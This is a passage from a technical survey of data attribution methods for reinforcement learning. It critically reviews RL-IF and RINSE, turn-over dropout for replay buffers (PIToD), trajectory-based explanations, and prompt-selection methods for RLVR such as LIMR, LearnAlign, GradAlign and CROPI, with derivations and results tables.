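RL-IF-full still includes only part of the sampling effect. In its implementation, a record's likelihood gradient covers only the probability of the chosen action in a given state. But in a 500-step episode, the state at step 300 depends on the 299 earlier actions, so an altered policy could reach different states. The implemented $B$ leaves out this effect, and also leaves out how changes in later actions affect the advantage estimate.

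PPO creates a different problem because the formula for $B$ omits a change in the probability ratio's denominator. In a re-simulated run, the altered policy collects the data, which changes both this denominator and the frequency of the action. The formula includes only the change in frequency.

These two changes cancel in the average update if states and advantages stay the same and clipping has no effect. Suppose the altered policy chooses an action 1% more often. If training replays recorded data, the action's ratio starts at 1.01 instead of 1, so the update gives that action about 1% more weight. The optimization effect therefore already includes the change in action probabilities, and adding $B$ counts it twice.

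The two-episode example used the plain policy gradient, where this problem doesn't arise. With a PPO ratio in the second update, the average estimate would be 0.103 without $B$ and 0.112 with it, while the correct derivative is 0.104. The inflated estimate is close to the full-removal effect of 0.113 only because two errors offset each other.

The KL penalty that Liu and colleagues use instead of clipping has a similar problem. It keeps the policy close to what it was at the start of the round. With recorded rounds, that starting policy comes from the original run, so the penalty pulls the altered run back towards the original one. In a re-simulated run, it comes from the altered run itself, so the penalty tends to preserve the difference between the runs. $A$ includes the pull towards the original policy, and $B$ doesn't correct it.

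RL-IF-opt is therefore a reasonable estimator of the replay counterfactual, but neither version fully represents re-simulation. Comparing the two versions doesn't measure the whole sampling effect.

### Tests against retraining

Liu and colleagues held later buffers fixed and compared RL-IF with the measured effects of removing single occurrences over one to five rounds. The correlation was high and fell slowly over more rounds. TracIn also did well over one round but not over longer periods. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* also reports a strong correlation with replay-LOO. These results support the optimization part of the formula.

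Other tests let the altered policy generate new data. They are the two-round LDS tests on Ant and HalfCheetah and the single removals on FrozenLake, for which Liu and colleagues calculated an ordinary correlation. The table gives means and standard errors:

| Method | Ant, LDS | HalfCheetah, LDS | FrozenLake, single removals |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TracIn | 0.055 ± 0.102 | 0.138 ± 0.037 | 0.538 ± 0.165 |
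| RL-IF-opt | 0.191 ± 0.037 | 0.218 ± 0.027 | 0.461 ± 0.161 |
| RL-IF-full | 0.192 ± 0.033 | 0.218 ± 0.026 | 0.687 ± 0.041 |

On Ant and HalfCheetah, following the optimization effect improved the scores, but adding the sampling term changed almost nothing. On FrozenLake, RL-IF-full had the highest correlation, and RL-IF-opt did slightly worse than TracIn. This suggests that the sampling term can matter, but the evidence is weak because the two versions of RL-IF differ by only about 1.4 standard errors, assuming the errors are independent.

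The FrozenLake figures aren't directly comparable with the other two columns, because one test removes single records and the other removes large subsets. FrozenLake is also a much smaller environment, where one record can have a more noticeable effect.

### Is the sampling effect minor?

Liu and colleagues argue that the optimization effect often dominates, and they support this with a theorem. It compares the product of matrices that carries a change through later rounds with and without the sampling terms. For a record from round $k$, it assumes the learning rate

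$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_0}{M(t-k)}.$$

After $N$ later rounds, the difference between the two products is at most

$$e^\alpha N^\alpha - 1, \qquad \alpha = \frac{G\sqrt{L}\,\eta_0}{(1-\eta_0\Lambda)^2},$$

times the product of the largest factors by which each round's optimization matrix can stretch a change. Here $G$ limits the size of a record's gradient, $L$ limits the average squared size of the likelihood gradient, and $\Lambda$ limits the curvature of the loss. The theorem requires $\eta_0\Lambda < 1$.

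If $\alpha$ is very small, the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But over 20 rounds, the bound rises from 0.49 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 53 at $\alpha = 1$, and a bound of 53 would not rule out a dominant sampling effect. The bound also compares whole matrices, not the effects on one record's score, so a record with a small optimization effect could still have a larger sampling effect.

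The assumed learning rate follows an unusual schedule, falling to half its initial value in the second round after the record under study, a third in the third round, and so on. Because the schedule depends on the record's round, a single training run cannot follow it exactly for records from different rounds. A rate that shrinks this quickly from the start of training could satisfy the bound for all records, but the experiments list one learning rate for each task.

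The tasks also differ in several ways that affect the theorem and the test results. The products in this table follow from the reported measurements and settings:

| Quantity | FrozenLake | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Largest measured curvature, $\Lambda$ | 1.3 | 65 | 2,400 |
| Learning rate, $\eta$ | 0.005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| $\eta\Lambda$ per update | 0.0065 | 0.0065 | 0.24 |
| Likelihood-gradient size, $\sqrt L$ | 2.4 | 12.0 | 12.2 |
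| $\eta\sqrt L$ | 0.012 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Weight of the KL penalty | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Optimiser | SGD | Adam | Adam |

In the first later round, the theorem's learning rate is $\eta_0/M$, so its curvature condition becomes $M\eta\Lambda < 1$. On Ant, this condition fails when a round has five or more updates. PPO passes over each Ant buffer 20 times, so each round has at least 20 updates and $M\eta\Lambda$ is at least 4.8. On HalfCheetah and FrozenLake, the condition fails at 154 or more updates per round. The theorem therefore does not justify neglecting the sampling effect on Ant, though this does not show that the effect is large.

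A separate theorem bounds the error of RL-IF's first-order approximation. Its condition is stricter because the learning rate must shrink as the number of later rounds grows. This condition also fails on Ant with these settings.

Liu and colleagues explain the FrozenLake result with the ratio $\eta\sqrt L/\Lambda$, which is about 18,000 times as large there as on Ant. Most of this difference comes from dividing by the curvature $\Lambda$, but in their theorem greater curvature increases $\alpha$. The factor $\eta\sqrt L$, which also appears in $\alpha$, is only about ten times as large on FrozenLake. The measured ratio therefore fits the three results, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

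The two-round tests also leave little time for a sampling effect to build up, as the refitting example showed. Suppose the learning rate is constant and the theorem's bound allows the sampling term to enlarge a change by 5% in each round, relative to the optimization effect. The bound is 5% after one later round and compounds to 165% after 20, though the true effect could be smaller.

Another limitation is that RL-IF assumes SGD, but the Ant and HalfCheetah experiments used Adam. This mismatch greatly reduced accuracy in Deng and colleagues' supervised experiments. Of the three tasks in these retraining tests, only FrozenLake used SGD, and only there did the sampling term appear to help.

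The evidence supports only the claim that RL-IF's sampling term added nothing measurable on two robot tasks over two rounds. It doesn't establish that the whole sampling effect is small in longer training runs. Liu and colleagues caution that their result may not hold everywhere, and they leave open the question of when sampling dominates. A useful test would repeat the comparison on the same SGD-trained task over increasing numbers of rounds, with a corrected treatment of the PPO ratio and the KL penalty.

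### Filtering with RINSE

RINSE uses RL-IF-opt to choose training data. It runs PPO for a window of several rounds and saves the buffers. It then scores each record by its influence on the policy at the end of the window and removes a share of those with negative scores. Finally, it returns to the policy from the start of the window and retrains it on the remaining records without collecting new episodes.

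The control experiments allowed up to five rounds per window and ended a window early if the average return fell. Longer windows helped up to about five rounds, after which the gains levelled off or slightly reversed. One reason may be that the recorded data become less suitable as the retrained policy moves away from the policies that generated them.

On Ant and HalfCheetah, RINSE gave better final results when its target used the policy at the end of the window and episodes from that policy, rather than the policy and episodes from the start. The end-of-window target gives RINSE information about later performance that IIF, which scores each round separately, doesn't have.

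Liu and colleagues compared the methods by how much data they needed to reach 90%, 95% and 100% of standard PPO's best performance. They used the same discard share for IIF and RINSE, choosing it in the control tasks by what worked best for IIF. The data figures below are percentages of what PPO needed, averaged over the three levels:

| Task | Data, IIF | Data, RINSE | Best return, PPO | Best return, IIF | Best return, RINSE |
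|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 86 | 75 | 734 ± 14 | 862 ± 146 | 1,643 ± 409 |
| HalfCheetah | 58 | 45 | 1,317 ± 92 | 1,438 ± 20 | 1,470 ± 39 |
| LunarLander | 53 | 50 | 99 ± 4 | 195 ± 8 | 195 ± 4 |
| BipedalWalker | 75 | 47 | 48 ± 7 | 111 ± 18 | 146 ± 13 |
| Hopper | 72 | 64 | 365 ± 12 | 404 ± 31 | 431 ± 21 |
| FrozenLake | 64 | 54 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Liu and colleagues report that RINSE needed 42.8% fewer rollouts than PPO on average. IIF's reduction was about 32%, calculated from the task figures, so local scores already provide much of the benefit. RINSE's advantage over IIF was clearest on BipedalWalker. On Ant, its average best return was almost twice IIF's, but results varied widely across the three seeds.

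RINSE saves more data than time because it has to score the records and train on them again. These steps added between 62% and 128% to the time per round. RINSE still reached PPO's performance levels sooner on four tasks, but it was slightly slower on Ant and 16% slower on FrozenLake. IIF was faster than RINSE on LunarLander.

Besides following changes through later updates, RINSE differs from IIF in using a later target policy, ranking records across several rounds and retraining from the start of the window. Any of these differences could account for some of its improvement over IIF. Running the same procedure with TracIn scores would show how much the matrix $A$ contributes.

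Liu and colleagues also used RINSE to reduce toxic text from the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo. Each window had two rounds of 64 responses. With the extra computation counted, RINSE reduced test toxicity on average more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as IIF. They measured this on a different set of prompts with a different toxicity classifier. At the same toxicity level, its responses were also somewhat more varied than those from standard training and scored better on a fluency measure.

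The comparison probably understates how well IIF can perform. In Hu and colleagues' detoxification experiment, IIF removed about half of each buffer. Here, both methods removed only 10% of the negatively scored responses, and IIF may need to remove a larger share to perform well.

Like other filtering results, this one provides little evidence about the accuracy of the scores. The experiment also did not test the sampling term, because RINSE uses RL-IF-opt. The scores relied on the Gauss–Newton approximation and a formula for SGD, although the model was trained with Adam.

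The windows are short enough that accuracy could be tested directly. An LDS test with 100 subsets and 32 reruns of each would take 6,400 training rounds, about as many as 21 of the experiment's 300-round runs. It could compare TracIn, RL-IF-opt and RL-IF-full on the same removals, with each altered model generating its own second-round responses.

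## Influence of stored experiences in replay buffers

RINSE goes back to a few recorded rounds and trains on them again. Off-policy agents do this routinely by storing their experiences in a replay buffer and training on random samples from it, so data from an early policy can still contribute to the last update. An experience here is a single step, made up of the state, action, reward and next state.

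Old data remain usable because these agents learn a Q-function, a model $Q(s,a)$ that predicts the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each sampled experience, training reduces the squared error

$$\left(r + \gamma \bar Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)^2,$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the Q-function. The current policy chooses the next action $a'$, so it doesn't matter which policy chose $a$. This step is called policy evaluation. Policy improvement then moves the policy towards actions with a higher predicted return, and the two steps together make one policy iteration.

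In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Humanoid, a simulated walking task, for 1.5 million steps. After each step, they drew 1,024 experiences from a buffer large enough to hold every experience. With uniform sampling, they would draw an experience stored at step 15,000 about 4,700 times during training, and one stored halfway through about 710 times.

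Removing an experience means withholding it from all of these updates. The rest of the buffer remains available for training, but it still depends on the removed experience because the policies that filled it had already learned from that experience.

### Leave-one-out for policy iteration

For an agent that trained for $I$ policy iterations, Hiraoka and colleagues describe the leave-one-out method as follows:

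1. Take one experience $e_i$ out of the final buffer.
2. Initialise a new policy and a new Q-function.
3. Train them for $I$ policy iterations on the remaining experiences.
4. Compare the new agent's performance with the original agent's.
5. Repeat this for every experience in the buffer.

The influence of $e_i$ is the original agent's performance minus the new agent's. Hiraoka and colleagues subtract in the opposite order.

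An agent usually adds one experience per iteration, so after $I$ iterations the buffer holds about $I$ experiences, and the method needs about $I^2$ iterations. $I$ typically ranges from a thousand to a million. For the Humanoid agent, the method would take 1.5 million complete training runs.

As written, the algorithm also trains the new agent on the whole buffer from the first iteration, while the original agent's buffer started empty and grew. The two agents would therefore differ even if no experience were missing. Comparing each new agent with one retrained on the full buffer would fix this and require only one more run.

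### Turn-over dropout

Hiraoka and colleagues avoid retraining with a technique from supervised learning. Ordinary dropout switches off a random part of a network at every training step. Kobayashi, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Estimation of Influence of a Training Instance*, introduced turn-over dropout, which always switches off the same part for the same example. It has three steps:

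1. Each example gets a fixed random mask that leaves about half of the network active. A random seed tied to the example regenerates the mask whenever training needs it, so there is no need to store it.
2. Whenever training uses the example, it runs and updates only the active half.
3. After training, the complementary half stands in for a model that never saw the example. The difference between the two halves' losses on a test input estimates the example's influence on it.

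This takes two forward passes per example. Kobayashi and colleagues scored 10,000 training examples for a BERT text classifier in 35 seconds, compared with 10 minutes for influence functions.

They also found that the complementary half's loss on the training examples stayed close to the test loss while the active half's loss kept falling, as expected if the complementary half had not learned from those examples. To test filtering, they removed the 1% of film reviews with the most harmful scores and retrained a classifier for electronics reviews. Accuracy rose from 77.0% to 78.3%, while removing a random 1% gave 76.8%. The result is modest, given that each condition had four runs and the two baselines had standard deviations of about one point.

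The masks can reduce the model's accuracy. On a sentiment task, accuracy fell from 90.0% to 88.3% with 5,000 training examples but hardly changed with 20,000. An image classifier's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 86.2%, and adding ordinary dropout raised it to 91.3%. The image classifier's early layers had no masks, so they could learn from every example, and some of that information could reach the complementary half.

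### From PI+ToD to PIToD

*Which Experiences Are Influential for Your Agent?* (Hiraoka, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2023) applies turn-over dropout to policy iteration. Its method, PI+ToD, gives each experience a mask that applies to the policy, the Q-function and the Q-function's slow copy. Estimating one experience's influence took less than 10 milliseconds on average, while a training run of 100,000 steps took about 8,000 seconds. At those speeds, scoring all 100,000 experiences would take at most about 17 minutes, while retraining once without each experience would take about 25 years.

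Masks that switched off much of the network harmed learning, so PI+ToD keeps 90% of the units that the masks cover active. The complementary part of the network has only the remaining 10%. Training never uses so small a network on its own, so if this part performs badly, its size may be the reason.

PIToD, the 2024 version, switches off half instead. Its policy and Q-function are each an ensemble of 20 small networks, and a mask decides which of the 20 are active. Let $m_i$ be the mask and $w_i = 1 - m_i$ the flipped mask. With the sign converted, the influence estimate is

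$$L(Q_\phi, \pi_\theta) - L(Q_{\phi,w_i}, \pi_{\theta,w_i}),$$

where $L$ is a performance measure such as the return, and the second term uses only the networks that $m_i$ had switched off.

Single experiences had a negligible effect on performance, even though training uses each of them many times. PIToD therefore gives one mask to each block of 5,000 consecutive experiences. This means it estimates the influence of short periods of data collection, and the Humanoid run has 300 of them.

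On Humanoid, PIToD took about 39 hours. Hiraoka and colleagues did not run leave-one-out on the same 300 blocks, but they estimated that it would take 462 days. By that estimate, PIToD is nearly 300 times faster, because it replaces 300 training runs with one.

### What the flipped mask removes

The flipped mask removes the direct updates from a block of experiences. Every other recorded experience stays in the buffer, so the method aims to estimate what the policy would have been if it had trained on the same buffer without that block. The estimate leaves out the block's effect on which experiences the policy collected later, because the complementary networks also trained on experiences that the full policy collected after learning from the block.

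Replay is less artificial here than in PPO, because a Q-function can learn from actions that another policy chose. But the recorded data may still lack states that an agent trained without the block would have visited.

The flipped mask doesn't fully achieve even the replay counterfactual, because the 20 networks learn together. Suppose block A trains networks 1–10, and then block B trains networks 6–15. Training on B corrects an error that depends on the joint output of networks 6–15, so networks 11–15 adjust to what networks 6–10 learned from A. A therefore influences networks 11–15 even though they belong to its complement.

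Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the block does not influence the complement, but their proof assumes that the active part learns almost entirely from its own block. This assumption is far from true with random masks, because each of the 20 networks trains on about half of all the blocks.

The comparison also includes differences unrelated to the block. The complement has about half as many networks as the full agent, and some combinations of networks perform better than others by chance. PIToD can instead compare the complement with the active half, which removes the difference in size but not the chance variation. Either way, the scores describe an agent trained with masks, and Hiraoka and colleagues accept that the scores may not apply to the ordinary agent a developer wanted to understand.

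### Checking the estimates

Hiraoka and colleagues tested PIToD on four simulated-robot tasks by measuring self-influence, which is an experience's influence on the agent's fit to that same experience. The active networks should have a smaller Q-function error on it than the complementary ones, and their policy should choose actions with a higher predicted return. The test counts how often the difference has the expected sign:

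| Task | Q-function | Policy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hopper | over 90% | over 70% |
| Walker2d | over 90% | over 80% |
| Ant | over 90% | over 80% |
| Humanoid | over 90% | over 90% |

The 50% chance level is probably too low a baseline for these figures. The target value in the Q-function test comes from a slowly updated copy of the active networks, which would tend to agree with that copy even on an experience that neither half had trained on. Running the test on such experiences would give the right baseline.

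Even a perfect result would show only that the masks keep direct learning separate. Checking whether the estimated effects on return are accurate would require retraining. A first retraining test could take much less than 462 days. If an iteration takes as long on Hopper as on Humanoid, retraining without 20 of Hopper's 125 blocks would take about two weeks on the same machine, not counting repeats to reduce noise.

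A second experiment came closer to testing the method against a known cause. Halfway through training on eight other control tasks, Hiraoka and colleagues inserted 5,000 experiences whose rewards had been multiplied by −100. These experiences had a strong self-influence on the Q-function in seven of the eight tasks. This is unsurprising, because a network that never trained on such large rewards will predict them badly, and a search for extreme rewards would also have found these experiences.

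More strangely, the corrupted experiences made the Q-function's predictions more accurate overall, according to PIToD. Hiraoka and colleagues suggest that these experiences interfered with learning from the others. The result might also be an error in the estimates, and there is no way to tell without retraining.

Old experiences can have a large influence under both versions of the method. With PI+ToD on Humanoid, the worst of three agents reached a return of about 500, while the others reached about 3,000 and 5,000. The worst agent's Q-function depended most on the oldest 40% of its experiences, and this dependence began to grow after about 100,000 steps. Hiraoka and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to early data, but part of the pattern may reflect how often training used those experiences.

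### Repairing weak agents

PIToD can also remove a harmful block's influence from an agent without retraining, by keeping the flipped mask on. Hiraoka and colleagues trained ten agents per task and picked the two with the lowest returns. For each of these, they tried every block's flipped mask and kept the one that gave the highest return. On Hopper, the average return rose from about 1,000 to over 3,000. They repaired Q-functions the same way, and on Humanoid the relative prediction error fell from about 30 to about 20.

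This is a useful repair, but weak evidence that the chosen block caused the problem. Suppose one of the 20 networks makes the robot fall. About half of the flipped masks switch off this network, and each of those would repair the agent, so about half of the blocks would look harmful whatever they contained. Hiraoka and colleagues found that some of the blocks with harmful scores showed the robot stumbling or falling, which makes the attribution more plausible. A better control would test an equal number of random masks that belong to no block. If the best of these worked as well, the repair would come from choosing among subnetworks and not from finding bad data.

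Measuring returns for the search also took up to 3 million additional environment steps, twice as many as the whole Humanoid training run.

### Trajectories in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Leave-one-out therefore has the same meaning as in supervised learning, because removing one trajectory doesn't change the others. Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) used this setting in *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories* to explain single decisions by retraining.

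Their method turns each trajectory into a vector with a sequence model and groups similar vectors into clusters. For each cluster, it then trains a new policy on the data outside that cluster. To explain an action in a given state, it finds the clusters whose removal changes the action most. Among these, it picks the one whose removal changes the dataset least, measured by the distance between vectors that summarise the data.

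Deshmukh and colleagues tested this on a grid world, the video game Seaquest and the HalfCheetah robot, with 8 to 10 clusters each. They write that the original policy's estimated value matched or exceeded that of every policy trained on less data. Their Seaquest results contradict this. The table shows four of the eight clusters:

| Cluster removed | Estimated value | States where the action changed | Decisions attributed to the cluster |
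|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 86.0 | – | – |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92% | 11% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94% | 3% |
| 5 | 87.3 | 93% | 31% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92% | 26% |

Removing cluster 3 eliminated almost all of the policy's estimated value, yet the method attributed only 3% of decisions to that cluster. It attributed more than half of decisions to clusters 5 and 7, although removing either one raised the value slightly. The retrained policies chose a different action in over 90% of states, even when their value hardly changed. Retraining may change most actions no matter which trajectories are removed. Comparison with a policy trained without a random set of trajectories would show how much of the change is specific to a cluster.

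In one study, ten people who knew the grid world chose the method's trajectory as the best explanation 70% of the time. This measures whether an explanation seems plausible, not whether it is correct. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* (Feng, Bot et al., 2024) confirmed that the method works but found its explanations harder for people to interpret in more complex environments. Another reproduction, *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (Abdel Sadek, Nulli et al., 2024), could only partly confirm the original claims.

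The later *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) attributes actions to shorter segments instead of whole trajectories, because a long trajectory can contain several behaviours. *TREX* (2026) extends trajectory explanations to agents with several objectives.

### Using masks in PPO or GRPO

Turn-over dropout does not require storing the data. A PPO episode could have its own dropout mask during the one round that uses it, and the part of the network not updated on that episode would still be available for comparison at the end of training. As in PIToD, the estimate would omit the episode's effect on which data is collected later. This omission could matter more in PPO because every later round uses only new data collected by the changed policy.

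PPO would also have to collect each episode with that episode's own masked network, which changes the training process further. If the full network generated an episode and only half of the network trained on it, the probability ratio would be wrong from the first step.

In GRPO, one mask should cover all the responses to a prompt. If each response had its own mask, the complementary part for one response could still train on the others, whose advantages depend on the first one's reward. Even a group may be too small to have its own mask. PIToD needed blocks of 5,000 experiences, even though training used most of them hundreds of times, and GRPO may use each response only once. Masks for entire rounds or categories of prompts seem more realistic.

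Switching off half of a pretrained language model would probably ruin it. Kobayashi and colleagues found that training became unstable when they masked all of BERT's layers, so for their sentiment classifier they froze the pretrained network and masked only the output layers and the adapters (small trainable modules added to the network). The same design could work for GRPO with adapters. An experiment with a planted behaviour, such as BehaviorTrace, could test it by comparing the effect of a flipped mask with that of retraining without the boosted prompts.

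## The value of a prompt in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Removing an episode changes the episodes after it, so every definition of its influence has to specify what happens to them. A prompt is easier to remove. The developer chooses the list of prompts before training, and the list stays the same whatever the policy does. We can therefore train with a prompt on the list, train again without it, and compare the results. If $X$ is the list and $x$ is one prompt on it, the value of $x$ is

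$$v(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta_{\text{final}}) \mid X\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(\theta_{\text{final}}) \mid X \setminus \{x\}\right].$$

The averages are over the random sampling of responses and the order of the prompts. The two runs generate different responses to the remaining prompts, but these differences are part of the effect of removing $x$, so the experimenter doesn't need to choose between replaying and regenerating responses. The experimenter must still choose whether to give the shorter list the same number of updates or the same number of passes. With the same number of updates, each remaining prompt appears slightly more often.

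Research on prompt values mostly concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a fixed rule checks each response. For a mathematics problem, the rule compares the final answer with a reference answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it can run tests on the code. A prompt and its reference answer therefore form a complete training item, even though the policy writes the responses.

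### Dependence on the pass rate

A prompt's pass rate $p$ is the probability that the current policy answers it correctly. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is zero if the policy always or never succeeds. GRPO then has no differences in reward between responses to learn from.

Yang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *GradAlign*, derive how a prompt's expected GRPO gradient depends on $p$. They assume 0/1 rewards and fresh responses, and they leave out clipping and the KL penalty. Let $q$ be the share of correct responses in a group, and let $m_+$ and $m_-$ be the average log-probability gradients of correct and wrong responses. Their result can be rearranged as

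$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{q(1-q)}\right](m_+ - m_-).$$

The first factor is the strength of the signal and depends only on the pass rate and the group size. The second gives the direction that makes correct responses more likely and wrong ones less likely. For groups of eight responses, the strength is:

| Pass rate | Reward variance | Groups with mixed rewards | Signal strength |
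|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.010 | 8% | 0.026 |
| 0.10 or 0.90 | 0.090 | 57% | 0.209 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 0.188 | 90% | 0.380 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 99% | 0.464 |

A prompt's contribution changes during training as the policy's pass rate on it changes. If the policy initially solves a problem 1% of the time, the prompt contributes little at first, most when the pass rate is near one half, and little again once the policy solves it almost every time. A prompt that the policy never solves at the start can still be valuable over the whole run, because learning from other prompts may enable the policy to solve it later.

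The derivation requires 0/1 rewards. Yang and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely actions that earn 0, 1 and 3. With groups of two, GRPO's normalisation preserves which action earned more but not how much more, so the expected update points in a different direction from the gradient of expected reward.

A strong signal can also be worthless. Yang and colleagues replaced the rewards of half the prompts in a mathematics dataset with coin flips. For these prompts, the responses with rewards of 1 and 0 are alike on average, so $m_+ - m_-$ is zero even though a pass rate of 0.5 gives the greatest strength. When a rule picked the prompts with pass rates closest to 0.5, 82% of its first selection were corrupted prompts. After 100 steps, the model trained with this rule averaged 15.2% on held-out competition problems, compared with 37.2% when prompts were chosen at random.

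### LIMR: following the average reward curve

Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, score prompts from the history of their rewards. They first train on every prompt for $K$ passes and record each prompt's average reward $r_i^k$ in pass $k$, along with the average over all prompts, $\bar r^k$. The score is

$$s_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k}(r_i^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_{k}(1 - \bar r^k)^2}.$$

Suppose the overall average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.6 over three passes. A prompt with rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 scores 0.91, and a prompt that the policy always solves scores 0. LIMR gives a reward of −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format, so a prompt that gets only such answers scores −2.2.

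Keeping the prompts with scores above 0.6 left 1,389 of 8,523 mathematics problems. After PPO training on these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 58.1% on three benchmarks, compared with 57.0% for the full set and 49.4% for a random set of the same size. The lead over the full set is tiny, amounting to seven of 500 problems on one benchmark and three of 160 sampled answers on another, with a tie on the third. The 8.7-point lead over random selection is more convincing.

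However, LIMR's score doesn't measure a prompt's effect on the policy. A prompt's rewards can rise with the average because the policy learned from other prompts, so even a prompt that was never used in an update could score highly. LIMR also needs a full training run before it can select prompts, so it saves computation only if developers reuse the selected set.

### LearnAlign: agreement with the other prompts

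Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LearnAlign*, avoid the full run by using gradients. They train briefly on a random set of prompts, then sample responses to every prompt and estimate its pass rate $p_i$ and gradient $g_i$. Each pair of prompts gets the score

$$S_{ij} = p_i(1-p_i)\, p_j(1-p_j)\, \cos(g_i, g_j),$$

and a prompt's final score is its average over all prompts $j$ in the training set. The factor $p(1-p)$, called learnability, replaces the length of the gradient to avoid favouring short responses.

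Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached 77.5% on the GSM8K test set after training on 1,000 of the roughly 7,500 training problems chosen by the method, compared with 77.0% for the full set and 75.6% for random selection. Without the learnability factor, the method reached 75.6%, so the cosine alone did no better than random selection on this test. With 2,000 problems, removing the factor lowered the result from 78.3% to 76.7%, which was still above the 75.5% for random selection.

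Li and colleagues also chose 1,000 prompts from a set of 17,000 competition problems. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks and one on code, the results in percent were:

| Training prompts | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 19.7 | 30.7 |
| 1,000 random | 34.8 | 48.1 |
| 1,000 chosen by LIMR | 39.0 | 45.9 |
| 1,000 chosen by LearnAlign | 42.4 | 54.6 |
| All 17,000 | 44.9 | 58.9 |

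LearnAlign did better than random selection on both models, while LIMR did better on one and worse on the other. On the smaller model, selection and training together took 11.3 hours with LearnAlign and 44.7 with LIMR, while training on everything took 42.3.

The gap between the subset and the full set is partly due to the amount of training. In these runs, the LearnAlign subset got 250 steps, while the smaller model's full-data run got 2,174. When Li and colleagues trained the 3B model on the subset for 2,000 steps, it matched the full-data run on GSM8K and beat it on two harder benchmarks. Comparing a short run on few prompts with a long run on many therefore understates how much a model can learn from the few.

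LearnAlign takes its reference direction from the training set, much like the filters that score episodes against the buffer they came from. If most of the training prompts are irrelevant to the skill a developer wants, a prompt's agreement with them is a poor measure of its value for that skill.

### GradAlign: agreement with trusted problems

GradAlign takes its reference direction from a small validation set whose rewards the developer trusts. With $G_v$ for the average GRPO gradient on those problems, the score is

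$$s_i = \cos(g_i, G_v).$$

Every ten training steps, the method samples new responses, recomputes both gradients and keeps the highest-scoring prompts in the next batch of candidates. It usually keeps 25% of them. Yang and colleagues compared it with LearnAlign, the 50% rule and random selection in three settings. These are the average test results in percent:

| Setting | GradAlign | LearnAlign | Pass rate near 50% | Random |
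|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Half the rewards replaced by coin flips | 44.4 | 39.1 | 15.2 | 37.2 |
| One puzzle game in a mixed dataset, 5% kept | 34.0 | 28.2 | 15.2 | 10.4 |
| Unchecked problems from the web | 47.1 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 45.0 |

The first setting used Qwen3-8B-Base, the second used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, and the third used Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math-Instruct on different benchmarks. GradAlign performed best in all three, but its lead was only about two points on ordinary web data that nobody had deliberately corrupted or mixed.

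In the puzzle test, problems from the target game made up 12% of the dataset and 93% of GradAlign's first selection, but someone who knew the target could have reached 100% by picking prompts by their source label. The coin-flip test is harder to pass with a simple rule. In that test, the corrupted share of GradAlign's selection rose from 18% in the first selection to 30% by step 100.

The validation problems also give GradAlign information that the other methods lack. To test whether these problems alone were enough, Yang and colleagues trained directly on the validation set, a past mathematics competition. The model did better on that competition, but on later ones it did not match GradAlign, which uses the problems to choose other prompts. GradAlign's extra gradients add about 65% to the computation of each round.

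### Influence from stored responses

Sampling responses to every candidate prompt is expensive. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, generating responses to a batch took about 320 seconds, while a forward and backward pass took 36. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* therefore samples each prompt's responses only once, from the initial policy $\beta$, and reuses them. At a later checkpoint $\theta$, it estimates the prompt's gradient as

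$$\hat g_\beta(\theta, x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|o_k|}\sum_t \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{k,t})}{\beta(o_{k,t})}\, \hat A_k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_{k,t}),$$

where $o_{k,t}$ is token $t$ of stored response $k$, and each probability depends on the prompt and the preceding tokens. The ratio gives more weight to tokens that have become more likely since collection. The score is the cosine between this gradient and the average gradient on validation problems, after a random projection that compresses both. With several validation sets, the method ranks the prompts separately for each set and adds up the reciprocals of a prompt's ranks.

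The training method built on these scores, CROPI, selects the top 10% of prompts, trains on them for 100 or 200 steps, then scores the whole set again. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with 47,000 prompts, these were the averages on two target benchmarks after 1,000 steps:

| Prompt selection | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---:|
| All prompts | 69.4 |
| Random 10%, renewed each phase | 68.0 |
| Top 10% by $p(1-p)$, chosen once | 69.1 |
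| Top 10% by influence, chosen once | 68.7 |
| Top 10% by influence, renewed each phase | 70.3 |

Full-data training needed 2.66 times as many steps as CROPI to reach the same accuracy, and about 2.2 times as much running time with CROPI's scoring included. Within 2,000 steps, CROPI's best accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 70.2% for full-data training. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the gains on the target benchmarks were also about one point. The main results tables for all four selection methods don't show how much results varied between training runs, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

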